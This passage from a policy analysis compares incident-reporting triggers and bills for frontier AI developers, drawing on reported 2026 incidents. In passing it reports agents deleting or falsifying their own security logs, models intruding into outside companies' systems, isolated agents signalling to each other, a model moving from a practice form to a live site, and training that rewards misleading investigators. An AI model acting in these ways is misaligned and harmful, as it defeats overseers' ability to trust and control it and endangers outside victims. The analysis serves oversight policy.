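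GovAI focuses more on what happens after a report. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would also have to plan a fix, and someone would check that they had carried it out. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified or deleted some of their own records, which supports the rules on data and means developers need to keep logs where their models can't alter them.

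The Stop Rogue AI Act, another House bill, would have the federal standards agency NIST write standards for tamper-proof logs and for inventories of AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). They could still help with another of GovAI's recommendations, more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Such methods might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own.

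### An illustrative rule modelled on Annex 2

None of these proposals copies the structure of Annex 2. The following rule is an illustration of how one might. The developer would always report three kinds of event:

1. A model ran commands, or took or changed data, on an outsider's computer without the owner's permission.
2. An outsider obtained the weights of a frontier model without permission.
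3. A model deleted or falsified the security logs of its own actions.

It would report any other event if the answer to at least two of these questions was yes:

| Question | Example of a yes | Example of a no |
|---|---|---|
| Could the event have seriously harmed someone outside the company? | The model had working passwords for a hospital | The model opened a public web page it was told not to visit |
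| Did the model do something its developer had not foreseen? | Isolated agents left messages for one another | The model used a flaw that the test had planted |
| Could other organisations have the same fault? | The flaw was in widely used software | An engineer mistyped one company's settings |
| Did the model get past a limit on what it could do? | It reached the internet from a closed test | The limit stopped it |

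### The five triggers compared

The table applies five triggers to the incidents of 2026. "Actual harm" means a death, an injury or serious damage to property, which is broader than the state laws' definition. "Deception of the developer" does not require increased catastrophic risk, although the state laws do. "Bypass" uses OpenAI's wording. "Any near miss" covers every unauthorised or unintended action that harmed an outsider or could have done so.

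The table includes the Australian case and one involving Google's Gemini. According to Fischer and Presta, Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

| Incident | Actual harm | Deception of the developer | Bypass of an outsider's security | Any near miss | Annex 2-style rule |
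|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board and compromised internal service | No | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes (questions) |
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes (list) |
| German wiki | No | Unknown | Doubtful | Yes | Yes (list) |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unlikely | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Yes (list) |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Unlikely | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (list) |
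| Gemini's three intrusions | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Yes (list) |
| Visa forms | No | No | No | Yes | Yes (questions) |
| Philadelphia tip | No | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| UK institute's test | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes (questions) |

This test favours the Annex 2-style rule because its list and questions were written with these incidents in mind. A fair test would use events from 2027. Some answers could change as more facts come out, especially for the Australian and Google cases.

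The triggers also differ in how much a developer must know before it can report, which affects how early it could have reported the events around the Hugging Face breach.

| Trigger | What else it would bring in | What the reporter must know first | Earliest date in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Little, apart from disputed cases | That someone suffered harm and the model caused it | 20 July, if copied data counts as harm |
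| Deception of the developer | Faked test results and hidden mistakes | What the model did, what it concealed and whether this defeated a control | Unclear; METR published evidence on 26 August |
| Bypass of an outsider's security | Perhaps successful hacking tests in closed environments | Who owns the computer and what information was at risk | 20 July |
| Any near miss | Many minor errors by agents in ordinary use | What the model did and what might have followed | 27 June, arguably late May |
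| Annex 2-style rule | Some misbehaviour by customers' coding agents | For the list, a fact from the logs; for the questions, a rough judgment | 5 July, arguably 27 June |

OpenAI's trigger would make the most serious known intrusions reportable, but it would not get them reported much sooner. It applies only once the developer learns that an outsider's system is at risk, and in July OpenAI did not learn this until after the attack had ended. The near-miss trigger and the Annex 2-style rule also cover failures inside the company, so they could have led to a report before the attack. On 5 July, agents had got past a limit by using a flaw in another company's software, so the answer to two of the four questions was clearly yes.

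The two-question rule requires a report on the visa forms because the model got past a limit in a way that its developer apparently hadn't foreseen. According to Hoefer, the model submitted 20 incomplete applications on the live website after a practice form failed to load. A report is worth having because a model that moves from a practice system to the real one could do much worse elsewhere, though some officials would consider it a waste of time when the forms did very little damage.

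### Volume and vagueness

The Frontier Model Forum's objection about volume applies mostly to the near-miss trigger. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges 80 losses of control. As a rough guide, if each of the Forum's six members had that many in a year, an authority would receive 480 reports. Reading them at three hours each would take 1,440 hours, less than one official's working year.

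That is manageable, but a near-miss rule might also require reports of the small mistakes that agents make constantly. Developers could count these minor events and send the totals at regular intervals. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic, aggregated reports, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to summarise the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If these summaries included weekly counts for each type of event, officials could look for rising rates with the statistical methods described earlier. They would also have a record of cases like the Philadelphia tip without having to read about each one.

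The Forum also warns that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, making their reports hard to compare. This is a fair criticism of "deception" and "loss of control", and even of OpenAI's proposal. A model that hacks a copy of a bank's website in a closed test has arguably shown conduct that "could" bypass the real bank's security. On that reading, every successful hacking test would be an incident. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring that the model reached, or tried to reach, a real system belonging to an outsider.

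The questions in the Annex 2-style rule have the same problem. By 27 June, an OpenAI team had known about the message board for a month, so the company's lawyers could have denied that it was unforeseen. The list leaves less room for argument, so it should cover the most serious events. In the study by Edelstein and colleagues, most of the unimportant events also met Annex 2's test for notification, so a two-of-four rule for AI would need a trial before anyone relied on it.

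Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. A trigger that requires proof of deception may therefore be least reliable for models that are most skilled at it.

### Trade secrets and the motive to test less

Reports from internal tests may reveal what an unreleased model can do or describe an unfixed security flaw. Developers reasonably want to keep this information from competitors and attackers. Moran's bill would exempt reports from public records laws and preserve trade secret protection. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to know.

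Developers already share this kind of information with their competitors, which weakens the objection. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum reports that the sharing has improved safety at several members. A first notice also needs little technical detail. It can name the affected outsider and the faulty tool without describing how the developer trained the model.

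The Forum has a better argument about its own exchange, which is that companies will tell their competitors less about problems if doing so creates a duty to report them to the government. Lawmakers can avoid this by tying the duty to the event, so that a developer must make the same report whether or not it has told anyone else. They could also exempt what a company learns from others through the exchange. But voluntary sharing doesn't seem to have been enough in 2026, since Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's public announcement.

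A duty to report what tests reveal may also lead companies to test less. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for testing, so that skipping a test breaks the law too. OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring during training and evaluation would help in the same way. It may be more valuable than the trigger OpenAI proposes, because it would make failing to monitor a violation, which none of the reporting deadlines does. Someone would still have to check that the monitoring worked, perhaps by planting a harmless test incident and seeing whether the company noticed.

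### Who should receive the reports

Arnold and Llerena warn that reports have little value if they stay in a state agency with limited authority. They expect the federal government to take the lead on national security and loss of control, since states often lack the expertise. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn from assessments of internal use.

The FRONTIER Act would replace the state reporting laws with a single federal system. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the Act would bar states from adding their own incident-reporting duties and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would have one form and one deadline, but if Congress chose a poor trigger, California could no longer fix it.

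The bill would also let the public send confidential reports, so Hugging Face could have reported the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from the public. It seems wrong to make review optional when the report comes from a victim, given that Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did.

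Under the same bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, so an incident like the Hugging Face breach might not meet the threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the result as a government that can see a lot but act only on large events.

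A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Congress would have to reconcile it with the FRONTIER Act, which makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds.

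In the 2026 cases, the ability to reach the right people would have mattered more than a power to shut down models. When OpenAI finally told Australia about the Medicare breach, it emailed a general public inbox. Each government could name an office to receive urgent AI notices, much as governments name focal points for WHO. The FRONTIER Act would help officials reach large developers by requiring those developers to register three contacts who can answer officials' questions.

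Neither bill's reporting section requires the developer to tell the victim or warn other companies. Moran's bill lets officials use reports to prevent harm, which probably allows them to pass on a warning but doesn't require them to. To warn others quickly, the recipient of the reports would need working relationships with software makers and cloud providers as well as with AI developers. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, may be better placed for this than a new office at Commerce. NIST sets standards and doesn't punish companies, so it might be better suited to receive near-miss reports. Warner's bill would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST within 90 days of becoming law.

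CSET proposes giving major investigations to an independent agency. This would keep the regulator from judging its own oversight. But the new agency would need staff who can read a developer's logs, and developers are competing to hire the same people.

International plans are much less developed. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, and Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States and its allies use this route. Moran's bill provides for sharing only within the US government. If an American developer reported that its agent had entered a hospital's network in another country, the bill would not require the US government to tell that country's government.
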